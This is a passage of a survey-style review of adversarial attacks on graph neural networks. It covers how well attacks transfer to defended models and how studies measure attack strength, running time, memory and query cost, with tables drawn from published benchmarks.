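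Part of the gap in the targeted tests comes from the adaptive attacker's better search rather than its knowledge of the defence. The transferred attack was always Nettack, but the adaptive attacker could use the best of several methods, including one that tries every possible flip near the target on the victim itself. The untargeted comparison is fairer, because the experimenters also ran the whole range of untargeted attacks on the GCN and transferred the strongest for each budget.

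### Why transferred attacks miss

An attack planned on a GCN can use its budget on edges that the defence discards. For example, SVD-GCN's simplified adjacency matrix drops most of the edges that Nettack adds. The matrix mainly preserves edges between well-connected nodes, which are the nodes that the adaptive attacks connected. An attacker planning against a plain GCN has no reason to choose these nodes, since each new edge to a well-connected node has little weight.

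Other defences have different weak points. The strongest attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, presumably because such links get past its filter. The strongest attacks on GRAND could link nodes at least as dissimilar as those linked in attacks on a GCN. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that no single altered graph is likely to defeat every defence.

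Knowing the victim's exact weights seems to matter much less than knowing which edges its defence will filter out. Nettack rarely became stronger when the experimenters gave it the defended model's weights instead of a surrogate's, but it became much stronger when it could take the filtering into account.

The experiments on RUNG, a defence proposed in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, agree with this. RUNG ignores a neighbour altogether if its representation differs too much from the node's own. The experiments used PGD to flip edges in Cora-ML after training, first against a two-layer GCN and then directly against each victim. The table gives accuracy (%) and, calculated from it, the transferred attack's damage as a share of the direct attack's.

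| Victim | No attack | 5% of edges, transferred | 5%, direct | Share | 40% of edges, transferred | 40%, direct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 93% | 49.8 | 48.4 | 96% |
| ProGNN | 85.6 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 86% | 53.2 | 51.3 | 94% |
| APPNP | 86.3 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79% | 53.0 | 49.0 | 89% |
| GAT | 83.5 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 66% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 82% |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 60% | 60.1 | 51.9 | 76% |
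| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 60% | 59.3 | 49.1 | 71% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 79.9 | 74.6 | 38% | 69.9 | 51.0 | 41% |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 16% | 77.9 | 65.1 | 34% |

The attack lost very little effectiveness when transferred from one GCN to another. It lost more when transferred to another plain architecture, and most when transferred to a model that removes suspicious edges. With 5% of the edges changed, GNNGuard looks 3.9 points better than a GCN under the transferred attack but is 0.7 points worse under the direct one.

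The contrast was even greater on Citeseer. With 40% of the edges changed, the transferred attack lowered RUNG's accuracy from 74.3% to 74.1%, while the direct attack lowered it to 65.3%. RUNG was still the most robust GNN under direct attack, so it does offer protection, but the transferred attack overstates how much.

In the table, the share rises with the budget for every victim. An attacker who can flip 40% of the edges can succeed even if many of the flips have no effect. A budget that large would be hard to hide, so the 5% results are more relevant to a careful attacker.

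The two measures of transfer can lead to different conclusions, as they do for GAT. At the larger budget, GAT lost 22.1 points to the transferred attack, while a GCN lost 36.6 when attacked directly, which gives a transfer ratio of 60%. But GAT lost only 26.8 points when attacked directly, so the transferred attack did 82% as much damage as the direct one. Much of the apparent failure to transfer arose because GAT was harder to damage with PGD.

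Real attackers seldom know the defence, so the transferred results may still be the more realistic forecast of how well their attacks would work. But these results don't show that the defence would hold against an attacker who guesses or learns how it works.

### Which source models work best, alone and together

Mujkanovic and colleagues also took the strongest untargeted attacks found on each of eight models (the seven defences and a GCN) and applied them to all the others on Cora-ML. The attack built for the victim was the most effective in 15 of 16 cases, counting evasion and poisoning separately for each model.

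For many victims, attacks found on some other model nevertheless worked well, especially those found on ProGNN. ProGNN is a GCN that trains on a learned, cleaned-up version of the graph, so attacks that still work after the clean-up may rely less on the details of one graph. Attacks found on ProGNN were also useful starting points for new ones. The poisoning attack on GRAND got stuck when it started from changes found on a GCN but worked when it started from changes found on ProGNN.

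For poisoning, the transferred attacks from RGCN and ProGNN as a pair were the strongest or nearly the strongest against every victim. Adding Soft-Median-GDC as a third source helped only marginally. For evasion, no pair or group of three was clearly best.

Using several copies of one architecture can also help. Mujkanovic and colleagues first planned changes on a trained ProGNN and then retrained it on the altered graph. The attack worked only if the retrained model had the same random start as the original, which an attacker could not normally arrange. They largely solved this by training several copies with different starts and picking one at random for each step of PGD. This tends to favor changes that help against all the copies over changes that help against only one. The 20 proxy GCNs that Ma and colleagues used in 2021 to choose features served a similar purpose.

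In tests, attacks built on RUNG worked well against other robust models but poorly against undefended or weakly defended ones. Models that limit the influence of outlying neighbours in similar ways were also most vulnerable to attacks built on one another, except for one called TWIRLS. These results suggest that an attacker who suspects the victim has this kind of defence should build the attack on a model with a similar one, even if the rest of the architecture differs.

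Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence that it is robust. SVD-GCN, the weakest of the seven defences, would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made to attack it.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies recommend different source models, but they also tested different things.

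| Study | Attack | Victims | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | new nodes, evasion | 12 competition defences | GCN |
| *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* | edge flips, poisoning | mostly undefended GNNs | GAT |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | edge flips, evasion and poisoning | GCN and seven defences | often ProGNN |
| *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* | edge flips, evasion | undefended and defended GNNs | a model similar to the victim |

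The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zou and colleagues did not include GAT among the seven sources they tried. It is still unclear why the GCN was a good source in one study and a weak one in the other. Attacks built on a GCN have worked well against GATs elsewhere, including the anchor nodes of Graph Universal Attack. In the RUNG tests on Cora-ML, the transferred PGD attack did 66% to 82% as much damage to a GAT as a direct attack.

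Attacks probably transfer differently in part because they change different things. TDGIA chooses edges mostly by its degree rule, whatever the source model, and uses the source mainly to set the new nodes' features. Metattack chooses every edge flip using the source's gradients, so errors in those gradients affect the whole attack. Continuous features may also make transfer easier, since an attacker can adjust them gradually and push far in a direction that several models share. SepAttack transferred better on graphs with continuous features, though perhaps partly because the attack was stronger there.

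Retraining is another possible reason, because a poisoning attack has to work on a model that has not been trained yet. The ProGNN experiments show that even a new random initialization can undo such an attack. But retraining does not always weaken an attack. In the RUNG tests on Cora-ML with 5% of the edges changed, a GCN had 74.9% accuracy after poisoning and 75.3% after evasion, while RUNG had 78.5% and 78.9%.

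The metrics also differ. Zou and colleagues measure how much accuracy the victims lose, so a strong attack scores well whatever its source model. ATR compares the transferred attack with a direct one, so a source model can score poorly because the direct attacks were strong. An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same attack from both a GCN and a GAT against the same victims and reporting the clean, transferred and direct accuracy for each.

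## How are an attack's strength, speed and cost measured?

Studies of attacks on GNNs use at least five measures of strength, and the same attack can do well on one and badly on another.

The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on all test nodes before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards. It suits untargeted attacks, but it measures only the net change. If an attack causes 60 new errors among 1,000 test nodes and corrects 20 existing ones, accuracy falls by only 4 percentage points. The measure is nearly useless for a targeted attack, since fooling the model about one target in a test set of 2,000 nodes lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

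Researchers usually score targeted attacks by the misclassification rate on a chosen set of targets. This rate depends on which nodes they choose and whether the model already misclassified some of them. Ngo and colleagues attack only correctly classified nodes, so their rate is zero before the attack. When Ju and colleagues tested G2A2C on Cora, the GCN misclassified 18.4% of nodes before the attack and 36.3% after it. If the attack corrected no earlier errors, it fooled the model on about 22% of the nodes it had classified correctly, which is the figure to compare with Ngo and colleagues' rates.

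The mean classification margin also reflects partial progress on targets the attack fails to flip. Like the loss, however, it can change a lot without any new errors. Suppose four targets have margins of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Reducing both high margins to 0.1 lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.1 without causing any errors, whereas reducing both low margins to −0.1 causes two errors but lowers the mean only to 0.4.

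The margin after an attack also depends on both the margin before it and how fast the margin falls. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) compared ways of choosing which nodes to train on. Two of them lowered the initial median margin but slowed its fall under Nettack. Such a defence could look harmful when measured after one edge change but useful when measured after ten.

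### Strength as a function of budget

Plotting an attack's success against its budget avoids having to choose a single budget. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* includes such a curve for an untargeted attack on ogbn-arxiv. The table gives accuracy (%) after the attacker changes a given share of the edges. SoftMedian and RUNG are defences that limit the influence of outlying neighbours.

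| Victim | No attack | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.9 | 63.1 | 48.9 | 41.8 |
| SoftMedian | 71.2 | 65.1 | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| RUNG | 70.2 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 61.2 |

At 1%, the two defences are equally good, but at 10% they are 11 points apart. The GCN loses 8.8 points of accuracy from the first 1% of edges, but only 1.4 points on average from each further 1% between 5% and 10%.

In targeted attacks, a fixed budget of edge changes is too small for some nodes and needlessly conspicuous for others. Five changes can replace the whole neighbourhood of an account with three friends but hardly alter that of an account with 100. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) therefore looks for the smallest number of edge changes that flips each target's predicted class, and uses this number as a measure of the node's robustness.

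The smallest budget found is only an upper limit on the number of changes needed, because a better search might succeed with fewer. Some targets may not flip within any budget the experimenter tries, which leaves the average smallest budget undefined. One solution is to report the budget at which a given share of attacks succeeds, as *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* does. On its graph of political blogs, a successful attack typically took more than 50 changes.

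### Two attacks that change places

Suppose two attacks each try to flip the same ten targets, with at most five changes per target. Attack A flips four targets with one change each and two more with two changes each, but fails on the other four. Attack B flips eight targets, using 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 changes, and fails on two.

| Budget | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
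| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

A succeeds four times as often as B with one change per target, but B succeeds more often with five, so papers that test only one budget can rank the two attacks differently. Averaged over the five budgets, A's success rate is 56% and B's is 42%. The median smallest budget that succeeds is also lower for A, at two changes compared with four. B is still the better choice for an attacker who can make five changes.

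This also happens with real attacks. When Ngo and colleagues poisoned PubMed and retrained a GCN on it, the misclassification rate with one change per target was 33.6% for PGD and 29.6% for PR-BCD. With five changes, it was 45.5% for PGD and 54.4% for PR-BCD.

### Time, memory and growth

An attack's running time includes one-time preparation, such as training a surrogate or a policy, and the time spent on each target. If preparation takes P seconds and each target takes t seconds, attacking n targets takes P + nt seconds. Reporting only t makes attacks with long preparation look faster than they are.

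Seconds also depend on the computer. A more portable measure is the number of forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, and backward passes, in which it computes gradients. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on attacking the confidence scores of GNNs, reports that its simplest attack needs one forward pass, one backward pass and a scan of the candidate edges for each change. The 40-step PGD attack on features in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* takes 40 forward and 40 backward passes, while SepAttack needs two forward passes to choose the better sign and no backward passes. Counting passes leaves out the rest of the search, which can be the slowest part.

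Whether an attack can run at all often depends on how much memory it needs. On ogbn-arxiv, a full adjacency matrix has 29 billion entries and takes up about 115 GB at four bytes per entry. Geisler and colleagues estimated that an untargeted PGD attack on this graph would need around 1 TB. Their PR-BCD attack needed 4.3 GB and took 1.55 seconds per round, or about 13 minutes for 500 rounds.

The memory an attack needs also depends on the victim model. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a defence that cleans the graph before classification. The defence can process ogbn-arxiv in batches on a 24 GB graphics processor (GPU), but a gradient attack on it has to store the representations of all the edges involved at once. The paper therefore tests the defence on that graph only with transferred attacks, and suggests that the large amount of memory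 needed to attack it could count as an advantage. Transferred attacks can greatly overstate a defence's robustness, so it is unclear how well this one would withstand an attacker with more memory.

How an attack's running time grows with graph size shows whether an attack tested on Cora, a small citation graph, is practical on a larger network. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains a policy by Q-learning. Once trained, the policy takes time proportional to the budget multiplied by the total number of nodes and edges, so with the same budget, a graph twice as large takes twice as long per target. Nettack's running time can grow faster. In a direct attack, it scores an edge from the target to every other node, so a larger graph has more edges to score. Zügner and colleagues note that each score requires an update over the target's two-hop neighbourhood,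 so each one also takes longer if nodes in the larger graph have more links.

### Counting queries

For an attacker who learns from the victim model's answers, the number of queries can matter more than computing time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) explains that queries may cost money, be hard to arrange, or expose the attacker if there are too many.

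Success rates for query-based attacks mean little without the query count, because more queries generally bring more success. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measured success at different numbers of queries. Its attack repeatedly tries edge changes and shifts towards those that worked. A reinforcement learning attack needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to do about as well, and its success rate was 10% to 20% lower when both attacks used the same number of queries.

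Evolutionary searches can require many queries. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) runs a new search for each injected node and evaluates a whole population of candidates in each generation. With 40 candidates, 25 generations and 20 injected nodes, this takes 20,000 evaluations. The number of queries may be lower, because the attacker can store earlier results to avoid repeating them.

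Query counts are comparable only if each query returns the same kind of answer. The comparison also depends on what the attacker can see without queries. *Cluster Attack* (2021), for example, limits the number of queries and lets the attacker see only a small part of the graph.

### When does a learned policy pay for itself?

A learned policy has a high preparation cost and a low cost per target. It becomes cheaper than a separate search for each target once the number of targets exceeds

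$$n^* = \frac{P_{\text{policy}} - P_{\text{search}}}{t_{\text{search}} - t_{\text{policy}}}$$

Suppose a policy takes 7,200 seconds to train and 0.01 seconds per target, while a greedy search takes 0.36 seconds per target and needs no preparation. The policy saves 0.35 seconds per target, so it makes up its training time after 7,200/0.35, or about 20,600 targets. Cora and PubMed both have fewer nodes than that, so an attacker who targeted every node once in either graph would finish sooner with the greedy search.

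The result depends heavily on how slow the search is. If the search took 8 seconds per target, the same policy would break even after about 900 targets. Policies are therefore most useful on large graphs, provided their training time doesn't grow as fast as the search time. The comparison also assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If the policy fails more often, as RL-S2V did on targets it could not query, the comparison overstates its advantage.

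Tao and colleagues timed their trained generator, G-NIA, on a sample of Reddit. It took 0.0025 seconds per target and 5 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 1.17 and 2,333 seconds for optimising each attack separately. These times exclude training, so G-NIA was faster overall on that test set only if its training took less than about 39 minutes. AFGSM, a gradient-based injection attack, took 0.027 seconds per target. To be faster overall than AFGSM, G-NIA would have had to finish training in about 50 seconds, though AFGSM was less successful on this graph.

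Preparation can sometimes be made faster. The search for anchor nodes in Graph Universal Attack takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the graph, the number of training nodes and the number of passes. When Zang and colleagues used a random 5% of the training nodes in each pass, the success rate fell by only 5% to 13%.

The same formula applies to queries. The evolutionary search that Dai and colleagues tested needs about 1,000 evaluations of the victim model per target. If a policy used a million queries in training and none afterwards, the search would match that total after about 1,000 targets.

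### Why a speedup may not carry over

*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), which introduced SGA, reports that SGA was 120 times as fast as Nettack in direct attacks on Citeseer. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, SGA was only 1.3 times as fast on Citeseer with one change per target, and 2.5 times as fast with five. The two studies used different code, hardware and settings, so both results could be right.

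An attack's measured speed can depend heavily on which steps are timed. On Cora, the benchmark's times show SGA to be 1.1 times as fast as Nettack if they include the work before the final choice of edge, such as extracting SGA's subgraph, but 63 times as fast if only the final choice is counted for both attacks. The times in SGA's own paper exclude training the surrogate, and its memory figures cover only storage of the graph or subgraph. SepAttack's time of 5 milliseconds per target on Cora is for an attacker who already has the victim model's weights.

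Batch size can also distort the comparison. A generator that handles 1,000 targets together in 2 seconds averages 2 milliseconds per target, but it might take 50 milliseconds for a single target because some of the work is the same for any batch size. An attacker with one target would then save much less time than the average implies. How long an iterative search takes also depends on when the experimenter stops it. Geisler and colleagues ran their single-target version of PR-BCD for 500 rounds on small graphs but found 30 rounds sufficient on much larger ones.

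*GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that copy a GNN instead of fooling it, reports time and memory use more clearly. It measures total time, query time, surrogate training time and peak memory separately, and compares them on only one type of GPU. Most of the attacks finished within minutes, but one that trains an additional model to reconstruct edges took hundreds to thousands of minutes.

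### Running times on the same hardware

Ngo and colleagues timed seven attacks on the same cluster, with Nvidia A40 GPUs. One of them, L¹D-RND, is a simple baseline that trains no model. It decides at random whether to add or remove an edge at the target. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. The table gives the time in seconds to attack 50 targets, with one or five edge changes per target, and the range of GPU memory used across five graphs with one change per target.

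| Attack | Cora, 1 change | Cora, 5 changes | PubMed, 1 change | PubMed, 5 changes | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 38–40 |
| FGA | 0.4 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 59.3 | 329–414 |
| SGA | 16.9 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 91–106 |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 21.4 | 153.8 | 553.6 | 63–65 |
| Nettack | 19.7 | 62.8 | 423.8 | 1,753.6 | 63–66 |
| PR-BCD | 159.2 | 163.3 | 173.8 | 173.1 | 132–196 |
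| PGD | 110.9 | 95.1 | 4,114.7 | 3,689.3 | 415–500 |

SGA works on a small subgraph, so its running time hardly changes with the size of the graph or the budget. It is far slower than FGA on Cora, but faster on PubMed with two or more changes. PR-BCD's running time is just as stable but longer. Nettack takes about as long as SGA on Cora with one change, and 89 times as long on PubMed with five changes.

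The memory figures are harder to trust. FGA and PGD need gradients for the whole adjacency matrix, which would take up about 1.6 GB on PubMed, yet both appear to use no more memory there than on Cora. The figures also cover only GPU memory, not the computer's main memory, so Nettack and GOttack may need more than the table suggests.

The benchmark also divides the time for one target into stages. The table shows the seconds for one change on PubMed.

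| Attack | Surrogate training | "Pre-attack" | Final choice of edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| FGA | 1.9 | 0.0005 | 0.28 |
| SGA | 10.5 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| GOttack | 1.9 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| PR-BCD | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| Nettack | 4.5 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| PGD | 2.8 | 155.7 | 2.7 |

Ngo and colleagues put the pre-attack stage at 96% of PGD's running time on PubMed and 55% of PR-BCD's. Despite its name, this stage contains the main optimisation for PGD and PR-BCD, and for SGA it is where the subgraph is extracted. For five of the seven attacks, multiplying the last two columns by 50 gives roughly the total for 50 targets, so the pre-attack stage is repeated for every target and the totals seem to leave out surrogate training. PGD is an exception, since its total is only about half what the stages imply.

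### What finished on ogbn-arxiv

The ogbn-arxiv graph is small compared with a commercial social network, but only L¹D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA completed the benchmark on it within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because the full matrix needs more than 100 GB and each GPU had 44 GB. Nettack took about 1,256 seconds per target for one change, and GOttack took about 615. At that rate, Nettack would need about 17 hours for 50 targets, and the benchmark required three runs at each of five budgets.

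SGA took 0.52 seconds per target, after 3.9 seconds of surrogate training, and PR-BCD took 13.3 seconds. Ogbn-arxiv has 63 times as many nodes as Cora. SGA takes 1.6 times as long per target on ogbn-arxiv as on Cora, while Nettack takes about 3,400 times as long.

SGA was also the most successful of the three. The table gives misclassification rates (%) for the two victim models that Ngo and colleagues could test in full.

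| Attack | GCN, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GraphSAGE, 1 change | GraphSAGE, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND, evasion | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD, evasion | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| SGA, evasion | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
| L¹D-RND, poisoning | 17.3 | 38.7 | 17.3 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD, poisoning | 22.0 | 39.3 | 17.3 | 26.0 |
| SGA, poisoning | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.0 | 74.7 |

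These rates come from a single data split, with three runs of 50 targets each, so a difference of 4 points is only six attacks out of 150. SGA leads by 13 to 49 points, so a few attacks either way would matter little. The order of PR-BCD and the simple baseline is less certain. In evasion attacks on GraphSAGE, PR-BCD was ahead with one change and behind with five.
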